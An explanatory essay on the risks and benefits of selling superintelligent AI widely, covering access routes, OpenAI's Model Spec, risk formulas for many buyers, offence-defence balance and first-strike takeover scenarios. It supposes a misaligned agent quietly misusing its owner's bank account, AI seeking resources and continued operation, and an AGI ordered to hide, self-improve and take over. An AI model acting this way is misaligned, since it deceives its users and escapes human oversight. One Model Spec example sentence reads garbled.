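# Could anyone buy a superintelligent AI, and what could they do with it?

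## What it means for a superintelligent AI to be for sale

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical computer system that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field of thought. The companies that hope to build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already sell access to weaker systems. Most of their customers are strangers who open an account, enter a credit card number and start giving instructions.

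If a company sold a superintelligent system in the same way, anyone with a credit card could have it do chemistry, law, programming and persuasion better than any living expert. Some customers would presumably use it to start businesses or look for treatments for a sick relative, and a few would use it to rob or kill. They would all have it at the same time, and their plans would often conflict.

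### Superintelligence, frontier models and agents

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the most gifted people in almost every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Social skills would greatly affect what a buyer could do with it, since most large projects depend on winning other people's cooperation. Bostrom left open how such a mind would work and whether it would be conscious.

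Companies and the scientific community do not meet the definition. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom pointed out that they are not single intellects and that they perform worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. So a billionaire who hires a law firm, a laboratory and an advertising agency has bought a lot of expertise but not superintelligence.

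Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard than superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would create, defines AGI as a system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The best specialists could still outperform a system that only just met this definition. No AI on public sale in December 2026 is superintelligent, and the developers' unreleased models were not superintelligent in November either.

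A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose that status without getting worse, because better ones are released. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a browser, a computer or a bank account. Most of what a buyer might do with a superintelligence depends on it being an agent, because a system that only answers questions leaves its user to carry out any plan.

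Deployment means putting a model to real work. A developer can deploy a model to millions of customers or only to its own staff, so a superintelligence could be in heavy use for months before any outsider could pay for it.

### Ways to get hold of a model

A credit card is only one way in. The routes differ mainly in who can stop the use once it has begun.

| Route | What the person gets | Who can stop the use |
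|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account. The model stays on the seller's computers, and the customer pays by subscription or by the amount of text | The seller |
| Trusted access | An account with abilities that the seller blocks for the general public, granted after the seller has vetted the customer | The seller |
| Open-weight download | A copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour | The person who holds the copy |
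| A job inside the developer | Use of the company's models, possibly before release and with fewer restrictions | The employer |
| Theft | A copy of the parameters, or somebody else's login | The thief, for a copy. The seller, for a login, once it notices |

The most important factor is whether the parameters leave the developer's computers. Anyone who has them can copy them, pass them on, and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot recall them. A thief who copies the parameters is in nearly the same position as someone who downloads them legally.

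Someone who has a large model's parameters still needs many specialised chips to run it. If they rent the chips, they depend on the provider, who may or may not know what they are running. The need for chips would constrain an individual more than a government or a rich criminal group.

Under trusted access, the seller stays in control but checks people before giving them the blocked abilities, whereas it gives ordinary accounts to nearly everyone and removes the people it catches misusing them. Employees are harder to classify. Their access depends on how closely the company watches its own staff, and a few insiders could have access to more capability than all paying customers combined.

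### What a hosted customer pays for

Paying for hosted access to a superintelligent AI is more like hiring through a temp agency than buying a machine. The customer chooses the work, but the provider sets the terms and can withdraw access.

OpenAI publishes its terms for the model's conduct in a document called the Model Spec. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority under a "chain of command", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Hard rules have the highest authority, and no customer can override them. They mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the chain of command. Defaults have less authority, and customers can change them. For example, a hard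 rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, because the policy against abuse has lower authority than the request.

The seller controls more than the model. OpenAI, for example, sets usage policies for its customers, monitors use and enforces the policies. The term "safeguards" covers measures like these, as well as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

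OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The revision kept the earlier division of authority, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The revision also puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions do not address. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

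These rules are a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not fully meet, partly because training cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons its developers did not intend, and then behave differently in new situations. This would be much more serious in a superintelligence, because its developers might be unable to check its work.

A customer who uses a model hosted by the seller cannot copy it, inspect its parameters or count on having it next month, but does keep whatever it has already produced. If the model has finished a piece of software, a chemical design or a profitable trade, closing the customer's account does not undo it. The seller can control only future work, and that control is less useful the faster the dangerous part of a job gets done.

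### Whose wishes the system serves

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the interview podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it is not. His example of misalignment is an AI that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. An intent-aligned system can still misunderstand an order or carry it out badly, because the definition concerns only what the system is trying to do.

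The word "we" is ambiguous. If it means whoever is giving the orders, a system that faithfully helps a poisoner is intent-aligned. A value-aligned system acts on values that are good for people in general, so it refuses some of what its user wants. It helps to reserve "misaligned" for a system whose aims neither its user nor its developer intended, so that a model that refuses the poisoner because its developer trained it to do so isn't counted as malfunctioning.

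OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, though value alignment may seem an obvious thing to want in a product that anyone can buy. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding morality for everyone. This is a fair worry, though the company already does some of that through its hard rules. The resulting product obeys its users across a wide range of requests and refuses requests outside that range.

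Suppose the owner of a small chain of bakeries gives an agent access to the firm's email and bank account and types, "Ruin my competitor."

A purely intent-aligned system would work out what the owner meant, perhaps by asking. It would find cheaper flour and better locations if the owner meant to take the rival's customers, but it would use the same superhuman skill to forge hygiene complaints and break into the rival's payroll if the owner meant that instead.

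A value-aligned system would help with the flour but refuse to help with the forgery. It might also decline to plan a legal price war meant only to put the rival's staff out of work.

A hosted system under rules like OpenAI's would fall between these. In one Model Spec example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of a reply that supplies the plan and disapproves of one that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically. By the same logic, the bakery owner would probably get help with a lawful price war without a lecture, but the forgery and the break-in would violate the hard rule against breaking the law.

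Nobody could predict from a request how a misaligned system would respond. It might refuse, or it might write an excellent plan, because satisfied customers keep it running, and meanwhile use the owner's bank account for something else. The owner could not tell from the reply alone whether this was happening.

None of this requires the system to hate anyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe that a system may seek extra resources and continued operation even when its final goal is harmless, because these can help it reach all sorts of objectives. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

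If the rival bakery has a subscription too, the two agents work against each other because their owners are rivals, even though each agent obeys its owner perfectly. People who worry about a world with many "unaligned" agents sometimes mean systems like these, which obey users who disagree with each other, and sometimes mean systems that obey nobody.

AIs that obey nobody and AIs that obey competing owners call for different remedies. Sienicki and Sienicki separate autonomous misalignment, harmful human use and competitive deployment because they may have different causes and need different safeguards, and they note that misuse can begin with a system working as intended. Research that makes AI more obedient would help with systems that obey nobody, but it would not reduce conflict between owners and might give each of them a more reliable weapon. Laws that punish owners deter people but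 do not directly restrain a system that nobody controls.

Competition between users can also turn one situation into the other. An owner who is losing to a faster rival has a reason to stop approving each step and let the agent act alone. If the agent is slightly misaligned, the owner is then no longer checking the steps that might have revealed it.

### Three questions

The first question is whether anyone will sell a superintelligence, and to whom. That depends on what developers release, what governments allow and what thieves steal. It also depends on proliferation, the spread of a capability to more holders.

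Uplift is the useful measure of what one buyer could do with a superintelligent AI. It is the difference between what a person can achieve with AI and what the same person could achieve without it. A superintelligence might write a perfect plan for a factory, but its user might still lack the land, machinery or permits to build it, so uplift could be enormous for some projects and modest for others.

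What happens when there are many buyers depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. It also depends on whether each holder would gain by striking first.

Selling superintelligent AI widely would reduce one danger and increase another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among its main dangers a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, and it recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, both within and across countries. Wide sales would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else. But the paper also warns of new bioweapons and drone swarms, and wide sales would give more power to the customers most likely to build them. Refusing to sell superintelligence to anyone outside the developer would be safer only if the people inside it can be trusted.

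Evidence about present models bears only indirectly on what would happen if a superintelligent AI were for sale. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating findings about existing systems from extrapolation to future ones, and they note that research can establish a particular kind of failure without showing how likely a catastrophe is. Some findings are harder to apply to future systems than others. Sales records show how companies have behaved with products that governments mostly let them sell, but companies and governments might both act differently with a system that could decide a war. An experiment in which AI helps a novice shows that some uplift exists, but a novice who fails with today's model might succeed with a better one. Tests of safeguards are probably the hardest to apply, because the people and programs that attack them today are much less capable than a superintelligence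 would be.

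## Arguments about what one buyer could do and why the number of buyers matters

### Easy nukes

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make one, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

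Bostrom argues that governments could not have kept the method secret for long. They might have banned nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Governments could then have confiscated glass and batteries, though some people would have hidden theirs. In his optimistic version of this history, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

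It was luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

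The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and no institution reliably solves global problems when national security is at stake. Most people care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

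Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes involve powerful states with reasons to strike first, but the one that matters most for AI on public sale is the "Type-1" vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation with it. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation, which Bostrom thinks would probably last only a few years.

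He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody could reasonably be confident it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it.

A superintelligent AI would matter here because it could find black balls sooner than human scientists would, and could show a customer how to use one.

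### Recipes for ruin and obedient AI

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, reaches a similar worry from the history of science. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he writes that deeper knowledge increases both the good and the harm that an ordinary person or small group can do. He asks whether the capacity for harm will grow until one deranged person can ruin a civilisation.

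For that to happen, somebody would have to discover what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a set of simple, cheap instructions that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually find one if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

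Nielsen's evidence is mostly about how surprising physics can be. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each light enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said it would never go off. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists worry more than economists do because their training gives them a feeling for how much potential lies hidden in matter. He concedes that a feeling is not an argument, but says a better one is hard to give because any route to catastrophe that a human can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. This reasonably explains the lack of concrete examples, but it also leaves little to test his expectation against.

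Nielsen thinks the amount of power a superintelligence confers matters more than whether a human is operating it. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone, could use a perfectly obedient system to do enormous damage.

In online debates about AI risk, some people argue that research on intent alignment is itself dangerous, because a small group could use an intent-aligned system to kill most other people and keep the world for itself. People who think mainly about extinction may give this outcome too little weight because some humans would survive, even though nearly everyone would die. People who make this argument tend to favour halting AI development over aligning AI.

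Critics answer that a government or company with such a lead would probably disarm its rivals and stop there. They also expect a superintelligence to end up making the decisions itself, whoever gave the first order. The first point is plausible for people who run a country or a company, but it gives little reason to expect the same restraint from a subscriber with a grudge.

### What happens as the number of buyers grows

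Suppose N people each have an AI that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each causes one in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. A given person causes no catastrophe that year with probability 1 − p, and the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^N. So the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table sets p at one in 10 million.

| Buyers | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
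|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | about 690 years |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | about 7 years |
| 10 million | 63% | over 99.9% | about 8 months |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 25 days |

At the top of the table, multiplying the buyers by a hundred multiplies the yearly risk by nearly a hundred. To keep the yearly risk below 1% with 100 million buyers, p would have to be below one in 10 billion, which is less than one person per year in the world's population.

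In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, used the same mathematics to estimate how long technical civilisations survive. If E is the number of people, groups or states able to end a civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that each one does so, the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Sotos counts only those who can both make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

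Biology could raise that number a lot. Sotos searched a database of medical papers and found over 1.5 million people who had published on genetic techniques in eight years. About 180,000 of them had five or more such papers. Far fewer people engineer organisms, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly bring E to 10,000. If P were then one in 10 million, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years.

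In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) later used the model to argue that superintelligence is a secondary concern. He imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who could each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median survival time is then 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more murderous than the biologists shortens that time by only 28 days.

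That calculation is right for a single machine acting for itself, but not for one that anyone can hire. If a million customers gained the biologists' abilities and were equally dangerous, E would rise from 3,000 to about a million, and the median survival time would fall from 231 years to about eight months. By Sotos's formula, selling access to a superintelligence could therefore shorten the survival time far more than the machine's existence alone would.

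These numbers all depend on assumptions, some of which are doubtful. For example, customers of a hosted model are not fully independent, because they all face the same safeguards. If those safeguards either hold for everyone or fail for everyone, and they fail in one year out of ten, the yearly risk could not exceed 10%, even with 100 million customers. This limit does not apply to people who download a model, because each can remove the safeguards from their own copy.

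The probability p could also reflect a few very dangerous people rather than a slight danger from everyone. If one person in 10 million is certain to attack, a million randomly chosen buyers have the same 9.5% chance of including one. Unlike in the case where everyone is slightly dangerous, a year without an attack would then be evidence that no attacker was among the customers, and the risk for the following year would fall if the customers stayed the same. But if people become dangerous over time, through illness or because they join a cult, the risk is renewed every year. Estimating how often people want to cause mass death requires historical evidence.

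Sotos also assumes that every attack works the first time. Real attackers may fail, and a failed attack would warn the police and lawmakers. But Bostrom suggests that once somebody had used an easy nuke, everyone else who was tempted would be familiar with the idea. The formula is useful for showing how fast risk can grow with the number of buyers, but it can't be used to make a forecast without knowing p.

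### Buyers who mean well

A buyer could also cause a disaster while trying to help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, so the planet cools anyway.

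The most optimistic person decides whether the act happens, and in a large group that person is usually too optimistic. Suppose an act is worth doing only if its value is above zero, and its true value is −1. Each actor estimates the value with a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. With twenty, it is about 97%. These mistakes happen even though no one in the model is selfish, malicious or biased.

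In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits. He reportedly said a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but Austin's rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

A superintelligent adviser would presumably reduce such errors. If the errors in the calculation were a fifth as large, a single actor would go ahead only about once in 3.5 million times, but with a million actors there would still be a 25% chance that at least one would. If they all consulted the same AI, they would tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of actors would matter much less. Better advice also does not help when people disagree about what is worth having. The model leaves out such disagreement by assuming that everyone wants the common good.

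Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. In one worked example with two actors, each should go ahead only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. An actor can follow this rule without talking to the others but needs a rough idea of how many there are. A customer of a widely sold AI would have to guess how many other customers were considering the same action.

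People acting alone have also done a lot of good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives as examples Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. It also quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that universal conformity might not have made history better. The essay is persuasive about ideas and leaks, because a society can examine a wrong idea and drop it, but less so about a self-spreading organism, which may be impossible to recall.

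### Power that cancels out and power that does not

If both sides in a lawsuit hire a superintelligent lawyer, neither gains much over the other. The same is true of two companies bidding for a contract or two candidates writing speeches. In these cases the AI gives its users relative power. The value of that power depends on what other people have, so giving everyone the same AI mostly cancels it out.

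A person's power to release a plague does not depend on how much power others have. If a neighbour has the same ability, two people could release a plague, and neither is any safer. The neighbour could threaten revenge, but this deters only people who want to go on living and who can be identified.

People who expect good AIs to neutralise bad ones are often thinking of relative power. Countering absolute power requires an actual defence, such as a vaccine that works and reaches people in time, and a better AI may not be able to provide one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The paper adds that in a field where AI is close to the best possible performance, defenders can no longer count on having a better model.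 The outcome then depends on whether the field itself favours attack or defence.

The power to cure a disease is also absolute, in the sense that a cure works just as well when everyone else has an AI. This is one of the strongest reasons for selling superintelligence widely.

### What many buyers could do for everyone else

The formula for catastrophes also applies to discoveries. If a million buyers each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of curing some serious disease, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed within a year. The cure could help people who had never used an AI.

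The developer could run a million copies of the system itself, but many buyers would also bring different knowledge and interests. The parents of a child with a very rare illness have a reason to spend every evening working on it, while a company choosing projects by market size would probably never get to it. A farmer knows which local pest is ruining the harvest. Inventors whose colleagues think they are wrong are sometimes right, and they would no longer have to persuade a laboratory to help them test an idea.

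History partly supports this optimism. Bostrom himself describes the effect of past inventions as overwhelmingly positive, and income per person, living standards and life expectancy have all risen over the last two centuries. Nielsen also calls the abilities on his positive curve wonderful. A rule that kept every dangerous branch of knowledge from the public would have withheld a great deal of useful knowledge, because the same branches are often both useful and dangerous.

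Wide access would also help people hold rulers to account. A local reporter with a superintelligence could read every contract a government had signed and find the ones that made no sense. The government would have one too and might use it to hide the evidence, so the reporter's advantage would depend partly on how the two systems compared. But if only officials had one, the reporter would be much worse off than today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar reason for keeping frontier AI widely distributed.

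These benefits are hard to weigh against a catastrophe, because a civilisation receives them only while it survives. Smaller harms are easier to weigh. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, suggests valuing AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that standard, selling the system widely could be worthwhile even if customers used it to commit many serious crimes, provided that no crime was large enough to stop the benefits.

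### Whether defence keeps up

The argument so far assumes that nobody improves their defences. Scholars of international security have mostly treated the offence-defence balance as fixed by the technology of the era. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how it changes when both sides invest more.

One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models concerns hidden flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search at random with equal effort. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker can use none. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of armies fighting along a border.

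The pattern appears when attackers can at first exploit gaps in the defence and the defender can eventually cover every point of attack well enough to stop any attack there. According to the paper, a warship under missile attack probably could not do this, because its own missiles would get in each other's way. The number of hits would therefore keep rising as both sides fired more. The paper leaves pathogen attacks and various forms of terrorism to future work, and those are the cases that matter most here.

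The last few flaws a defender misses are especially important when there are many attackers. If there are ten flaws, the defender has found nine, and twenty attackers have each found one at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one attacker has found the flaw the defender missed. If the defender has found all ten, the number of attackers makes no difference.

Defenders can also use several defences at once. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance of at least one breach as 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. This is the N-buyers formula, except that each attacker must now get through n separate defences, each of which fails with probability p. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by any of five attackers to about one in 1,000. Keeping it there against a million attackers takes only about 25 such defences.

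Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defence they have broken stays broken for them until somebody notices. With 100,000 attackers and 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to break, a 5% chance of detection at each attempt keeps the risk of a breach just below 5%. A 10% chance of detection reduces the risk to about one in 100 million.

This is the best mathematical reply to the N-buyers argument, because the number of attackers can grow enormously while the defender adds only a few layers. But it requires the layers to fail independently, and a superintelligent attacker might look for one weakness that gets it past all of them, such as an administrator with every password. Lohn's examples are also about computer networks, which can have passwords, firewalls and monitoring one behind another, whereas it is hard to list 25 independent obstacles between a new biological virus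 and the people it infects.

It is risky to generalise from software to biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses work by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing information about software flaws can help defenders more than attackers because programmers respond by fixing them. Armies, however, do not publish the locations of their land mines, since this would help attackers avoid them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

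In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that societies will cope. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that they consider contests between attack and defence a normal result of new technology, as with guns and armour or computer viruses and antivirus software. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning stronger protection against attacks whatever tools the attackers use. They warn that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

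Part of this objection is the claim that nobody will have a superintelligence to sell, which cannot settle what would happen if someone did. The part about resilience does not depend on that claim. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that the argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, while the argument about jobs depends on the slow spread of AI through companies that have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

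Slow adoption by defenders might make misuse worse. A hospital needs a budget, a contract and staff training before it can use a new AI to protect its computers, while a criminal needs only an account. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, that growing investment can favour defenders only if they actually invest. Money and good policy could mostly fix this problem for ordinary software, but nobody has shown that even a well-funded defence would succeed against engineered diseases.

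### Materials, time and money

An AI that nobody has connected to the outside world cannot hurt anyone. Sotos distinguishes the intelligence that makes a plan from the means of carrying it out, such as laboratories, weapons or speech. A superintelligence's plan might require seven billion doses of a modified virus, or the DNA sequence of every living person. Producing these would take time however clever the AI was, and somebody might notice in the meantime.

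Research has bottlenecks too. Nielsen acknowledges that science depends on many facts that people have to observe, sometimes over long periods, so an army of super-Einsteins might help less than one would expect. He believes superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks but run into new ones.

Bottlenecks can greatly reduce the risk in the N-buyers model, because only people who can carry out the whole plan count towards N. Suppose a million people have the AI but only one in 1,000 can also get the laboratory, the materials and the money. Then N is 1,000, and if p is one in 10 million, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 0.01%. Restricting who can buy certain equipment could therefore reduce the risk as much as restricting who can buy the AI.

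How much a shortage of materials or equipment restrains an attacker depends on the weapon. A shortage of enriched uranium has restrained everyone who wanted a nuclear bomb, including some governments. A contagious organism copies itself, so an attacker needs to produce very little of it. Sotos observes that this makes delivery simpler but not trivial. Computer attacks need even less equipment.

A superintelligence could also help its user get past the bottlenecks. It could earn the money, find suppliers that ask few questions, or persuade a laboratory technician that the work was for a vaccine. It might find a method that needs no laboratory. The attacker would still have to wait for things to grow and for parcels to arrive, but people making a real vaccine would face the same delays and would also have to produce enough for everyone.

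## Arguments about many buyers whose AIs compete

The N-buyers model counts people who want to attack the world but leaves out those who would attack only because they fear each other. If thousands of people each hold an AI that could overpower the rest, someone who would be content to live in peace might still attack, because waiting means trusting everyone else to wait.

### First to attack wins

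In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argues that competition among many buyers' AIs could end in extinction or permanent dystopia, even if researchers learn to make AI do exactly what its user wants. Herd, who works on alignment, wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping until he had thought through the consequences.

He expects the first AGIs to follow orders. He thinks the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's, and that a system that follows instructions is easier to build than one that acts on good values. Competition for customers may also lead companies to build AIs that follow orders. A commenter on the forum post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that if Google built an AI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did whatever the customer wanted,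 and customers would buy that one.

Someone could try to stop everyone else from getting an AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "pivotal act" for a step drastic enough to prevent others from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Herd thinks AI will improve too gradually for the first AGI to stop its rivals with a single act like that. It would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage their work and then monitor the world for new projects. That might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

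If nobody does it, AGIs spread to more and more people. These AGIs soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version helps build a more capable one. Herd asks how long it would be before somebody told their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It might set up robotic factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, and keep developing weapons until it had one that worked. Whoever does this first probably wins. Herd calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once, with more players joining all the time. Vicious people have an advantage because they attack while better people hope for peace. The world has so far survived a similar standoff over nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have those.

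Two days later, after discussing the essay with readers, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGI spread. He also concluded that humanity could survive for a time with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but he did not think this could last indefinitely unless the AIs found ways of cooperating that nobody has yet thought of. He hopes the first holders will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely and enforce the ban with as little violence as possible.

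Readers noticed a conflict between two steps in the argument. If whoever attacks first wins, the first person with an AGI could attack and then prevent anyone else from building one, which is a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, a victorious attacker can't stay dominant for long, because somebody will build another AGI. Herd answers that a pivotal act can succeed and still kill many people, so decent people may put it off until somebody worse does it and does more harm. This answer works only if some later AGI holder will accept more deaths than the first would, which is uncertain with five holders but close to certain with millions.

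### What the weapons would have to be like

Herd assumes that attackers have the advantage. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre works out when this would be true. Either attack has to be easier than defence, or a small lead in intelligence has to outweigh a large lead in resources. Someone also has to be able to build and use the weapon cheaply or quietly. If these conditions do not hold, Tyre thinks there is much less need for a pivotal act.

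To explain the condition about intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, and asks how many extra drones the weaker AI needs to make up the difference. If a few are enough, the rest of the world, with its weaker AIs but much more of everything else, could defeat an attacker with a smarter AI. If no realistic number is enough, even a slight lead in intelligence decides the war.

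Nuclear weapons meet the condition about attack, since countries can do little to stop a nuclear missile except threaten to retaliate. But the bombs are too expensive to meet the condition about cost, and this has let other countries limit their spread.

Tyre believes that all the conditions will probably hold, because the attacker chooses how to attack. Suppose there are 20 unrelated ways to attack, and each has a 95% chance of favouring the defender. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. New inventions add more ways to attack. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AI scientists appear, Tyre expects the next generation to change the odds again within months.

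A reader of Tyre's essay objected that by this logic Russia should have crushed Ukraine, since it could choose among many kinds of attack. Tyre also mentions the German submarines of the First World War, which nearly cut off Allied shipping but didn't win the war. He replies that aggressors usually want to take things from their victims rather than annihilate them, and that AIs might fight wars that are more total in order to remove future competitors. Past wars may therefore understate how destructive wars fought by AIs would be.

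The argument from choice is convincing about destruction, where one undefended route is enough. It is weaker about conquest, because a conqueror has to survive the attack and then keep power against everyone else's AIs, so succeeding by one route may not be enough.

A state's mistaken fear that its weapons are vulnerable could be as dangerous as real vulnerability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts worry AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such plans and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues answer that a state might still shoot quickly in a crisis if it believed its weapons were vulnerable. They add that nobody can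 count AI the way spies count planes or missiles, so two sides might each expect to win.

### Greed or fear

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do. Herd's game has this form if holders would rather rule the world than share a peaceful one. A few people surely would, but most people with a superintelligence would already be getting richer and healthier in peacetime, and they could lose everything in a war. They would prefer that nobody attacked, and would attack only if they expected somebody else to.

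Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a game of this kind, because even the winner risks a great-power war, losing control of the AI, and the collapse of its own political system. In the paper's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is above 1/9.

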